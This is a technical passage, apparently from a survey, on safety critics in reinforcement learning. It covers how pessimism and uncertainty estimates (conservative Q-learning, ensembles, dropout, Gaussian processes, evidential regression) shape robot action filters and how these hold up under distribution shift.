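For a lookup table, the minimum has an exact formula. Let b be the share of the records in a state that contain action a, and p the probability that the current policy picks it. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

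Q(s,a) = T + α × (p/b − 1)

Suppose the parcel robot braked in 90% of its records beside the ledge and accelerated in 10%, and its new policy chooses each action half the time. With α at 0.05, the rating for accelerating rises by 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.20, and the rating for braking falls by about 0.02. If the policy chose each action as often as it appears in the data, p/b would be 1 everywhere and the critic would gain no pessimism.

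Under this formula, a single action's rating can fall below its target, even though the average rating over the policy's own actions cannot. Suppose the robot accelerates in 30% of the records, the true risk of accelerating is 0.55, and the policy now accelerates only 1% of the time. With α at 0.5, the rating for accelerating drops by 0.48 to about 0.07, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow it. A neural network won't follow the formula exactly, but an engineer should check individual ratings as well as the average.

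### Beyond the stored states

The extra term acts only at stored states, but it still gives some protection at the edge of the data. If the robot's records stop at the entrance to the unexplored corner, the entrance is a stored state and driving into the corner is an unrecorded action. Once the policy starts to propose that action, training raises its danger rating and the filter may block it.

If someone instead pushes the robot into the corner or starts it there, the robot relies on ratings that the term never directly adjusted, so they depend on how the network generalises. The network may extend the high ratings from the entrance into the corner, or the low ratings from the safe floor nearby.

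*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the penalty to states the policy would reach one step from the recorded ones. It predicts these states with a trained model of the environment and lowers their reward values. A safety critic could raise its risk ratings for the same states. One-step predictions avoid the errors that build up over longer ones, but they limit the protection to states near the data.

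### Five robot tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their critic on five simulated tasks. In the first two, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze of traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and, in a separate task, push a block without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They ran each method with four random seeds.

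The critic filtered actions during training and also supplied the risk estimate that constrained the policy. The filter's threshold was (1 − γ) times the difference between the failure limit and the previous round's failure rate, with the rate subtracted from the limit. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 0.03, the threshold was at most 0.0003, and it was negative if more than 3% of that round's episodes failed. Few actions could pass, so the program sampled up to 100 and, if none passed, took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

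This last rule limits the effect of pessimism, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change which one is lowest. Picking the lowest of several noisy ratings also tends to favour underestimates.

The competing methods were CPO, an ordinary learner with no constraint, the same learner with 10 points deducted for each failure, and a filter built on an ensemble of 20 critics. The conservative critic cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. CPO and the ensemble also got close to zero failures, but much later than the conservative critic did.

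Failures remained even with the limit set to zero. They were frequent early on but dropped after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the network's errors early in training. They also point out that an agent with only a failure signal must fail a few times to learn what failure is. In the car task, adding 1,000 hand-labelled records of safe and unsafe positions before training substantially reduced failures.

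Their theorem doesn't cover this early period, and its conditions are hard to meet later too. The theorem subtracts the critic's overestimate from the trust-region bound that CPO uses. With the experiments' settings and the paper's worst-case figure for the remaining constant, the overestimate would have to exceed 28 for the theorem to guarantee the limit, but the critic's outputs can't exceed 1.

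It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from pessimism. Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which is odd because α controls pessimism, the method's central idea. One possible reason is that the policy stayed close to the data, so p/b stayed near 1. The paper doesn't report a run with α at zero, which would have shown how much pessimism contributes.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, because it compares a standard and a conservative critic trained with the same underlying algorithm on six simulated tasks. Average cost during training was about 7% lower with the conservative critic on two tasks, practically the same on one, and higher on three. This suggests that the benefit depends on the setting. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because the tasks had graded costs and the learning algorithm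 was different from the earlier study's.

### How pessimism turns into over-caution

Suppose the true risks near the ledge are 0.02 for braking, 0.15 for coasting and 0.60 for accelerating. If pessimism adds 0.3 to each, the ratings become 0.32, 0.45 and 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks all three actions, including braking, which is safe. A policy can still learn from these ratings because braking remains the best choice by the same margin.

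If pessimism adds 1 to each rating and the program caps the ratings at 1, all three ratings become equal. The policy improves by following the slope of the critic's rating, which is how much the predicted risk changes when the action changes slightly. That slope is now zero, and multiplying it by a larger Lagrange multiplier still gives zero.

Small additions can grow this large because they accumulate over steps, like the critic's other errors. With γ at 0.99, an average addition of 0.005 per step approaches a total of 0.5 in a long episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if α were far too high, no action would pass the filter and the program would sample forever, so they stop it after 100 attempts. The blocked robot then collects no data that could correct the false alarms.

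Bethell and colleagues describe the result as a flat risk map, on which dangerous and merely unfamiliar places have similar ratings. They also point to harm in areas that are already safe. In the middle of the platform, the true risk is the same everywhere, so only reward should guide the robot. If the critic inflates the ratings more on the less-visited half, a large multiplier can make the policy steer toward the other half instead of following the reward.

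Conservative Q-learning has the same weakness when it estimates reward. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) traces the method's overly cautious policies to penalties that are too strong inside and outside the data.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues' remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic, varies the pessimism from record to record. It gives each record in a training batch an *influence* score u, based on how the critic's output for that record responds to small changes in the network's weights:

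u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

Here g is the list of those responses for the record, the sum runs over the batch, and δI is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. If ten records have identical responses and share nothing with the rest, each scores about 0.1. A record unlike any other scores about 1. The weight on the pessimism term is then log(1 + u), doubled if the record's predicted cost is above the batch average. A rare record with high predicted cost therefore gets a weight of about 1.39, and a common one with low predicted cost gets about 0.10.

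The scores may vary less in a large network. The experiments used batches of 64 records and networks with more than 65,000 weights, enough for every record to have its own pattern of responses. If they did, the formula as written would give nearly every record a score of 1. But Bethell and colleagues report that prediction error rises almost steadily with the score, so their scores evidently carried some information.

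The pessimism term compares recorded actions with actions drawn uniformly at random, instead of from the policy. A policy that has learned to avoid danger rarely proposes dangerous actions, so random draws are more likely to include them. The sign of this term is probably misprinted in both the full paper and the short version that Bethell and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, so it is worth checking before reimplementing the method. Minimising the loss as printed would lower the ratings of the random actions, but the stated aim is to raise them.

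A second step, called refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty. After each update, the program picks the highest-scoring records in the batch and finds each one's nearest neighbours among the stored records. It then trains the critic towards the average cost of those neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. A penalty discourages large changes to the critic's earlier predictions.

### Sharper maps and mixed results

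Bethell and colleagues tested the accuracy of the risk maps by comparing them with the true costs in CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in the risk map | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes (gradient error) | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Separation of hazards from safe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
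| Concentration of predicted danger | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The new critic's gradient error was 83% lower than the standard critic's. The conservative critic separated hazards from safe areas best, which Bethell and colleagues attribute to uniform inflation. That can't be the full explanation, since adding a constant everywhere would change neither the separation nor the slopes. A gradient error of 1.95 suggests that the conservative critic inflated its danger estimates much more in some places than in others.

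The trained agents then ran ten times on each task. The table shows the average cost per run, with the share of runs that completed the task in brackets. In the CarButton tasks, the car must press the right button and avoid hazards and wrong buttons.

| Task | Cost budget | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) |
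| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |
| Robot arm reaching a point | 5 | 3.1 (100%) | 3.0 (100%) | 2.5 (100%) |
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 0.1 | 0.5 (–) | 16.0 (–) | 0.2 (–) |

CarButton2 shows why cost alone is a poor measure of a safety critic. The agent with the standard critic had a perfect safety record but never pressed the right button. It was also more over-cautious than the agent with the conservative critic, so an agent can be over-cautious even when its critic wasn't trained to overestimate danger.

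Bethell and colleagues write that their method breaks the trade-off between safety and performance. The completion rates partly support this, since of the three critics' agents, only theirs finished every run on the five tasks with a completion rate. The costs do not support it, because their agent exceeded its budget on four of the six tasks, by a factor of four in CarGoal2, and its average cost in CarButton1 was twice that of the agent with the conservative critic. Their headline reduction of about 40% in violations compares their agent's training cost in CarButton1 with that of an agent that had no safety mechanism. The agent with the conservative critic had a lower training cost on that task than theirs did.

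Ten runs are also too few to rank the critics by cost. In CarGoal2, the new critic's average cost is 20.3 with a spread of 24.6, and the conservative critic's is 27.0 with a spread of 17.5. In CarGoal1, the average and spread for each of these critics are consistent with nine runs at zero cost and a single run at 7 for one critic and 20 for the other. The difference in CarButton1 is just as uncertain.

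### When interpolation erases a hazard

Refinement appears to help on these tasks. Without it, the average cost in the ten runs was higher on all six, for example 24.0 instead of 13.6 in CarButton2. Averaging over neighbours works well if risk changes gradually between records, but it fails if a hazard is narrower than the distance between records.

Suppose the platform has a long slot, 5 centimetres wide, that can tip the robot over, and most recorded positions are 10 centimetres apart. One record is of a fall in the slot and has a cost of 1. It is unlike the others, so it gets a high influence score and the program selects it for refinement. If its five nearest neighbours are all on safe floor, its new target is 0. If one is another fall, 5 centimetres along the slot, and the other four are safe and 10 centimetres away, the target is 20 / (20 + 4 × 10), or about 0.33. But the program gives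 priority to neighbours with confident predictions, so it may leave out the second fall.

An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so refinement always flattens an isolated peak. Ordinary training still pulls the record towards its true cost, and the penalty on large changes slows the flattening. But refinement runs after every update, so small shifts can add up.

The targets may have another problem. The formula appears to average the costs recorded at single steps, whereas the critic predicts all the cost still to come. If so, a record from two steps before a fall would get a target near 0, because nothing had yet gone wrong at that record or its neighbours.

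An engineer can check for both problems before training by computing the target that the neighbours would give for every recorded violation and for the steps leading up to it. If that target is below the filter's threshold, the engineer can leave the record out of refinement or collect more data around it.

### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Training a critic to be pessimistic is worthwhile only if it raises some danger ratings more than others. Adding 0.05 to every rating has the same effect on a filter as lowering its threshold by 0.05, and the threshold is easier to change after training. The threshold had a large effect in the cart-and-pole task from *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. With a threshold of 30 on the critic's scale, the agent made no mistakes in any run but explored very little. With a threshold of 70, it explored more widely but made many mistakes.

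Some methods make the critic more pessimistic where uncertainty is higher. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes each target from the higher estimate of two randomly drawn critics, so the target rises only where the two disagree. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned model's uncertainty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cost of every step. Its agent switches to a known safe policy when the cost so far plus the predicted cost reaches the budget.

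The theorem specifies how large λ must be to guarantee safety, and the required value can be very large. With γ at 0.99, ten state variables, random noise of 0.1, a confidence factor of 2 and the remaining constant at 1, it is about 8,200. A model uncertainty of 0.001 in one step would then add about 8 to the predicted cost, so a robot with a small budget would hardly ever leave its fallback policy. An engineer who picks a smaller λ by experiment loses the theorem's guarantee.

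Researchers disagree about how pessimism should change during training. *SHAPO* (2026) compares two schedules, both of which gave better combinations of reward and safety than ordinary PID Lagrangian. It favours the one that starts with low pessimism, so that the agent explores, and raises it as data accumulate. In Gao and colleagues' method, the artificial cost instead shrinks over time. The right order depends on where the early failures happen. Failures in a simulator do no physical damage and provide useful examples, so low initial pessimism makes sense there. A robot that learns on real hardware needs the most caution at the start, when its critic is least accurate.

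To set α, an engineer can train critics with α at 0 and at several values spaced by factors of ten, then run each one in a simulator and record misses on the steps before failures, false alarms on steps known to be safe, and the share of tasks completed. The best choice is usually the smallest α that reduces misses to an acceptable level. If the results barely change with α, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests, the term may have little effect. If the critic rates all the actions in a state almost the same, including braking and accelerating beside the ledge, α is probably too high.

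The added pessimism depends on p/b, so the same α has a stronger effect as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour. A critic that was suitably cautious at the start of a training run can therefore become over-cautious by the end, even if α stays the same.

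## Estimating how unsure the critic is

A safety system needs both the critic's risk estimate and a measure of the critic's epistemic uncertainty to be cautious only where data are missing. The influence score in the Uncertain Safety Critic is one such measure. Most other measures compare several plausible predictions for the same state and action.

Researchers began applying this approach to robot safety in 2017. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a drone and a model car to predict collisions from camera images and to slow down when the prediction was uncertain. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to return the robot to its starting position. They stopped the task when an ensemble of critics estimated that the robot was too unlikely to get back.

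### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of M critics that start from different random weights. The program asks each one for a rating and computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

μ = (1/M) × Σ Qᵢ(s,a)

σ = √( (1/M) × Σ (Qᵢ(s,a) − μ)² )

Where records are plentiful, training pulls all the critics towards the same value. Elsewhere, their outputs depend more on their starting weights, so they tend to differ. The method assumes that the spread of these outputs roughly matches the range of values consistent with the data.

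Critics vary more when each trains on different data. Kahn and colleagues drew a separate data set for each network by sampling the records with replacement, a method statisticians call bootstrapping (unrelated to bootstrapped targets). Each set omits about 37% of the original records. If only one record shows a fall at some spot, there is an 89% chance that some of five networks train on it and others don't, in which case their ratings of that spot will probably disagree.

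*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses a weaker form of resampling, in which each critic skips a fresh random 20% of every training batch on each pass. The critics still train on nearly the same data, because after five passes a critic has only a 0.03% chance of never having trained on a given record.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, keep the members apart by adding a fixed random network to each one:

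output = (trained network + ρ × fixed network) / (1 + ρ)

The constant ρ sets the strength of the fixed part. The trained part learns to cancel the fixed part where there are data but not elsewhere, so the members' predictions still differ away from the data.

An ensemble of M networks requires training all M and evaluating each one at every decision. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real vehicles, which had to react in real time. On the USB task, Shithil and Liu measured 8.2 milliseconds per decision for an ensemble and 2.4 for a single critic. Their robot acts ten times a second, so both fit easily within each step, but an ensemble might be too slow for a faster control loop.

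A small ensemble of critics may be enough. In Eysenbach and colleagues' pushing task, an agent with one critic failed to learn and needed many manual resets. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 critics, reduced the resets slightly. Hou and colleagues saw no clear gain from using ten critics instead of five.

### Dropout and Bayesian approximations

Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the network's weights w. Training data D turn a prior distribution p(w) into a posterior:

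p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

The variance of a predicted outcome y then splits into two parts, a decomposition that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe as the usual one for regression:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | w)] + Var(E[y | w])

The first part is the aleatoric estimate, which is the predicted noise averaged across sets of weights. The second is the epistemic estimate, which is the variance of the mean prediction across sets of weights. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for most deep networks, so engineers approximate it.

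*Dropout* is an approximation that takes little compute. During training, the program randomly switches off each unit of the network with probability p, usually to prevent overfitting. If the program keeps doing this at prediction time, every pass through the network gives a slightly different answer, and the standard deviation over K passes serves as the uncertainty estimate. This takes one trained network and K evaluations. Shithil and Liu measured 4.2 milliseconds per decision.

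Kahn and colleagues note that dropout underestimates uncertainty, and they combined it with an ensemble. A simple case shows another weakness. If dropout acts only on the inputs hᵢ to the last layer, and wᵢ are that layer's weights, the variance is:

p / (1 − p) × Σ (wᵢhᵢ)²

The number of records doesn't appear in this formula, so more data reduce the variance only if they happen to change the weights or the features. The engineer can double the variance just by choosing a different p.

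A *last-layer* approximation treats only the final layer as uncertain. The rest of the network turns each state-action pair into a list of features h, and ordinary Bayesian linear regression gives the variance:

variance = hᵀ (Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ / s² + I / t²)⁻¹ h

The sum runs over the records, s is the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, and t is the prior standard deviation of each weight. Suppose s is 0.2, t is 0.5 and h has length 1. With no records, the standard deviation of the predicted risk is 0.5. Four records with the same features reduce it to about 0.1, and a hundred to 0.02.

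This method uses little more computation than a single critic, and its uncertainty estimate shrinks with data, as it should. But it takes the features as given. If the network represents a glass floor and an open hole with nearly the same features, a hundred safe steps on the glass will also make the estimated uncertainty for the hole low.

### Gaussian processes for small problems

A Gaussian process does without a network. The engineer chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the risks at two points should resemble each other. A common choice is k(x,x′) = v × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points, v is the prior variance and ℓ is the distance over which risk may change noticeably. The variance at a new point x is:

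variance = k(x,x) − kᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k

The symbol k without arguments is the list of kernel values between x and each record, and K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of records. With v at 0.25, ℓ at 0.5 metres and a single noise-free record, the standard deviation is 0.10 at 10 centimetres from the record and 0.50 at 1 metre. Far from all data, the standard deviation always returns to its prior value, which is not guaranteed for any neural network.

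The matrix K has one row and one column per record. For the parcel robot's 5 million transitions, it would have 25 trillion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of records. Gaussian processes therefore suit problems with a few thousand records and a handful of state variables, unless the engineer uses further approximations.

For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the records are, not on what happened there. If ℓ is too large, a narrow slot between two safe records gets a low risk and a low uncertainty. The formula also treats the targets as noisy measurements of the true risk, but a critic's targets are mostly its own estimates, whose errors are correlated.

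### Evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced a way to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from one pass through one network. It puts a prior on the mean and variance of the outcome instead of on the network's weights. The network learns to output the parameters of a distribution over those values.

Shithil and Liu built a safety critic this way. The program first converts each training target into log-odds, z, so that it can take any value. It models z as normally distributed with an unknown mean and variance, and the critic outputs four numbers that describe what it has learned about them:

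- m, the expected mean, which the logistic function turns back into a risk between 0 and 1
- ν, the strength of the evidence for that mean, roughly a count of imaginary observations
- α and β, which describe the variance

The aleatoric variance is β / (α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β / (ν × (α − 1)). Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = −log p(z | m, ν, α, β) + λ × |z − m| × (2ν + α)

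The first rewards predictions that fit the targets. The second penalises strong evidence for a wrong prediction.

For example, with m = −2.94 the predicted risk is 5%. If α is 3, β is 1 and ν is 1, the epistemic variance is 0.5. That exceeds the USB task's limit of 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over despite the low predicted risk. Shithil and Liu used two such critics and acted on the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates. A decision took 2.6 milliseconds, barely more than with a single ordinary critic.

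The method assumes that ν will be low in unfamiliar states, but ν is itself a network output and has not been trained on those states. Kahn and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 to networks that output a mean and a variance. They argued that such networks are trained only on the recorded data, so nothing guarantees a high variance for unfamiliar inputs.

### From uncertainty to a decision

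Suppose five critics rate an action at 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.29, and the threshold is 0.1. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these ratings and to two other sets. The last rule compares the mean with the threshold and separately requires σ to be below 0.05.

| Rule | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.29 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.14 | 0.02 five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08, accept | 0.028, accept | 0.02, accept |
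| Mean + σ | 0.185, reject | 0.084, accept | 0.02, accept |
| Highest rating | 0.29, reject | 0.14, reject | 0.02, accept |
| Mean, with a limit on σ | σ = 0.105, reject | σ = 0.056, reject | σ = 0, accept |

For the first action, averaging hides one critic's high risk estimate. Adding more than 0.19σ to the mean is enough to reject the action. The second action's low mean offsets the critics' disagreement under "mean + σ", but not under a separate limit on σ.

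Rejecting actions based on the highest risk rating in the ensemble becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If each critic independently has a 5% chance of rating a particular safe action as too risky, the action is rejected 23% of the time with five critics and 92% with 50. The real increase is smaller because the critics' errors are correlated. Using the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (σ) is easier to adjust, but it can be just as strict. With five critics, no rating can be more than 2σ above the mean, so "mean + 2σ" rejects every action that the highest rating would reject.

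Kahn and colleagues computed the standard deviation before converting the networks' raw outputs to probabilities, because the conversion flattens differences near 0 and 1. Suppose five networks output log-odds of −11, −9, −7, −5 and −3. The mean plus two standard deviations is −1.34, which converts to a risk of 0.21. If the program converts the outputs first, the same rule gives a risk of 0.05, and the program accepts the action.

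To choose a vehicle's speed, the program multiplied the cautious collision estimate by the square of the speed and added the product to the task's cost, so the vehicle slowed down instead of stopping when the estimate was uncertain. In simulation, a drone that accounted for uncertainty had slower collisions during training, though a large weight on σ also hurt its final performance. To test whether general caution would work as well, the researchers replaced σ with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and 100 made it safer but badly hurt task performance. The real-world evidence is weaker, because the car's 13% reduction in crashes above 0.6 metres per second is based on only two training runs per setting.

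Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules for aborting a task, using several critics that estimate how well the robot can return to its start. Low values signal danger. The strictest rule aborts if any critic's value falls below a threshold, the middle rule if the mean does, and the most permissive rule only if every value does. In a small grid world, only the most permissive rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of using several critics came from less biased predictions in new states, regardless of the rule.

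A separate uncertainty limit is useful in practice because the log then records whether the filter stepped in for high risk, which calls for a different route, or for high uncertainty, which calls for more data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses such a limit for a learned controller of a power grid. When the epistemic uncertainty of a proposed action is too high, a slower and more conservative optimisation program takes over. Instead of switching, the driving system by Li, Yu and colleagues makes its safety constraint stricter as uncertainty rises.

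Hou and colleagues use disagreement only during training. They subtract a multiple of σ from the action scores used to train the policy, then discard the critics. Without the critics, the finished robot computes its actions quickly, but it has no warning when it meets an unfamiliar state. The penalty also has an effect only when the Lagrange multiplier is above zero. On a four-legged walking task, the multiplier was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so disagreement can explain little of the result there.

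### When all the critics are wrong

The last column of the table shows the dangerous case. Suppose all five critics predict 0.02 for an action that leads onto the loose panel in region B, where half of all entries end in a fall. The standard deviation is zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero, so every rule accepts the action.

One reason the networks agree in this way is that their training data come from the same records. If none of those records shows a fall on the panel, no resampled data set will contain one. Another reason is that the networks share an architecture and inputs. Five networks of the same design, given images from the same camera, will probably all treat a panel that looks like floor as floor.

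The standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error shows what goes missing:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average prediction, over many possible data sets and training runs, and the truth. For the panel it is about −0.48. The ensemble's σ² estimates only the variance. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no method of this family can include the bias, because measuring it would require knowing the truth. They demonstrate this with an ensemble trained on a curve that bends sharply in one region. All the networks smoothed over the bends, so their epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. The error appeared instead in the estimate of data noise, although the data had almost no noise.

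If the critics differ only in their starting weights, σ doesn't capture even the full variance. It includes the randomness of training but not the randomness in which records the robot collected.

### Shared and independent targets

How critics compute their targets can also remove disagreement between them. With *independent targets*, each critic computes its target from its own estimate of the next step. With *shared targets*, all the critics train towards the same number, such as the mean of their estimates. Li, Yu and colleagues average over the ensemble, and Hou and colleagues take the target from a separate network.

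Suppose the five ratings from the table, with mean 0.08 and σ 0.105, belong to an action at the entrance to the robot's unexplored corner. The robot is three steps away, on a well-recorded path, and γ is 0.95. If the critics learn from independent targets, discounting over the three steps reduces the mean to 0.069 and σ to 0.090 at the robot's position. "Mean + σ" is then 0.159, and the filter rejects the approach. If the critics share their mean as the target, they all learn 0.069, so σ is zero and the filter accepts the approach.

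A cautious shared target, such as the mean plus σ, keeps the warning in this example by raising the target. But Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that such targets can have the opposite effect. They studied agents that maximise reward, for which a cautious estimate is a lower one. They derived formulas for the final estimate in very wide networks.

With independent targets, the program combines the errors from all the steps and then takes the standard deviation. A standard deviation is never negative, so the correction can't make the estimate more optimistic. With shared targets, the program takes a standard deviation at each step and then adds them using weights that depend on how the network generalises. Some weights can be negative, because raising a network's output in one place may lower it in another. For example, standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 with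 weights of 1 and −0.5 give a total correction of −0.05, which would put a safety critic's danger rating below the plain average.

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small random simulations with linear models and excluded those whose values could diverge. Of the rest, 221 produced at least one optimistic estimate. Training each critic on its own independent targets prevents this fault, but not an error that all the critics share.

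### Disagreement and danger

Disagreement measures how much the ratings depend on the particular data and training run. It does not directly measure danger. On the worn patch, σ would be near zero after enough records, despite the falls. In a newly opened, empty storeroom, σ may be large even though there is nothing to fall off.

Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement between critics picks out regions missing from the training data. For 15 fixed policies, they deleted one region from the training records and retrained the critics. As a control, they deleted the same number of records without targeting a region. They then measured the probability that a state from the missing region shows more disagreement than a state from elsewhere. This probability was 0.10 to 0.17 higher than in the control. Disagreement therefore responds to gaps in coverage, but it can also come from unstable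 training, and Hou and colleagues don't treat it as a probability of failure.

### The dispute over evidential uncertainty

Evidential methods face a more basic objection. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed that the loss functions proposed for evidential classifiers give the network no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They extended the result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) and concluded that no loss function seems to provide this incentive. Part of the reason is that outcomes show how often falls happen, so a loss can reward accurate risk estimates, but they don't show how ignorant the network was.

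The safety critic's predictions of z depend on ν and β only through β × (1 + ν) / ν. In the earlier example, ν and β were both 1, which gave an epistemic variance of 0.5, so the filter blocked the action. With ν at 10 and β at 1.82, the predictions and the fit to the data are the same, but the epistemic variance is 0.09 and the filter allows the action.

Only the second term of the loss distinguishes the two settings, and it favours the smaller ν however many records there are. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the strength of this kind of term acts as an uncertainty budget. In a simulated classification task, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh data sets to measure how much its predictions varied. The evidential estimates were far from this measured variation, especially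 where there were no data.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the network can't learn from records where its uncertainty is very high, because the training signal from them fades to zero. The paper adds a term to the loss to restore the signal.

Defenders of evidential learning concede part of this criticism. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret evidential classifiers in Bayesian terms, with the network's evidence acting like extra observations added to a prior. But they accept that the method leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, because it uses a single set of them. They argue that it measures uncertainty about the distribution of outcomes for a given input. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, claims only that the estimate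 is a useful heuristic.

Jürgens and colleagues also accept that evidential methods can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Detection only requires the method to assign higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, and evidential methods often do. Shithil and Liu's critic became less uncertain about one type of USB failure each time they increased its training data, from 10% to 50% to 100% of 200 recorded trajectories.

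A safety filter, however, compares the uncertainty with a fixed limit, so the scale matters as well as the ranking. Retraining the same critic with a different weight λ can change the whole scale, so an engineer has to set the limit on held-out runs, for instance with conformal prediction, and set it again whenever the critic changes.

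## How well uncertainty-aware critics work under shift

An uncertainty limit that works on held-out runs may not work in a scene the robot has never encountered. Researchers test this by changing the conditions after training and measuring how well the critic predicts failures, or how often the robot fails while a filter acts on the critic's ratings. The two results can differ because the robot's failure rate also depends on the fallback behaviour and on which mistakes the critic makes.

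### Predicting failures in unfamiliar scenes

Shithil and Liu compared the evidential critic with an ordinary critic that gives a single risk estimate, a critic that used dropout with ten passes per decision, and an ensemble of five. They used three tasks. In simulation, a robot arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three or carried a nut to a peg. On real hardware, an arm plugged in the USB connector. To create a shift, they moved the cameras, blocks, nut and peg in simulation. On the real robot, they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables.

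Each critic's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe trajectories it flags and the share of safe trajectories it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the USB results under shift.

| Critic | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single risk estimate | 51% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Dropout | 40% | 23% | 0.58 |
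| Ensemble | 43% | 15% | 0.64 |
| Evidential, risk only | 54% | 36% | 0.59 |
| Evidential, risk and uncertainty | 57% | 9% | 0.74 |

The ensemble scored higher than the single critic only because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed 57% of the dangerous trajectories, while the single critic missed 49%, so an engineer who worries mainly about accidents might prefer the single critic. The full evidential critic did better on both measures, but it still missed 43% of the dangerous trajectories.

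In familiar scenes, the ensemble and the full evidential critic had each caught 82% of the unsafe USB trajectories. Under the shift, the ensemble's detection rate fell by 39 percentage points and the evidential critic's by 25. The evidential critic's false alarm rate also fell, from 14% to 9%. It therefore raised fewer correct alarms and fewer false ones in unfamiliar scenes, where an uncertainty trigger should raise more. The shift was large. Shithil and Liu measured each scene's distance from the familiar ones in the critic's internal features, and it rose from an average of 1.2 to more than 8.5.

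On the two simulated tasks, the full evidential critic also had the highest balanced accuracy under shift. It scored 0.80 with the blocks and 0.65 with the nut, compared with 0.74 and 0.59 for the ensemble. With the nut, it flagged only 48% of the unsafe trajectories. Dropout flagged 55% of them, but also almost half of the safe ones.

It is hard to say how much of this accuracy comes from the uncertainty estimate. The filter steps in when either trigger fires, so adding the uncertainty trigger to the same critic at the same risk threshold can only add alarms. Yet the full version raised fewer false alarms than the risk-only version in all six comparisons (three tasks, each with and without a shift), so something else must have differed between the two versions. Perhaps the risk-only version had a lower risk threshold to make up for the missing trigger.

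### Calibration and speed

Shithil and Liu also measured how well each critic's confidence matched its accuracy on the USB task. They used the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Under shift, the error was 0.09 for the evidential critic, 0.13 for dropout and 0.30 for the ensemble, compared with 0.07, 0.29 and 0.38 in familiar scenes.

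Dropout and the ensemble thus look, surprisingly, better calibrated on scenes absent from their training data, probably because the mix of cases changed. For the ensemble, a ranking score that doesn't depend on how common positive cases are barely changed under shift (0.88 and 0.89), while average precision, which falls when positive cases become rarer, dropped from 0.87 to 0.21. Comparing the critics with each other under one condition is therefore safer than comparing one critic across conditions.

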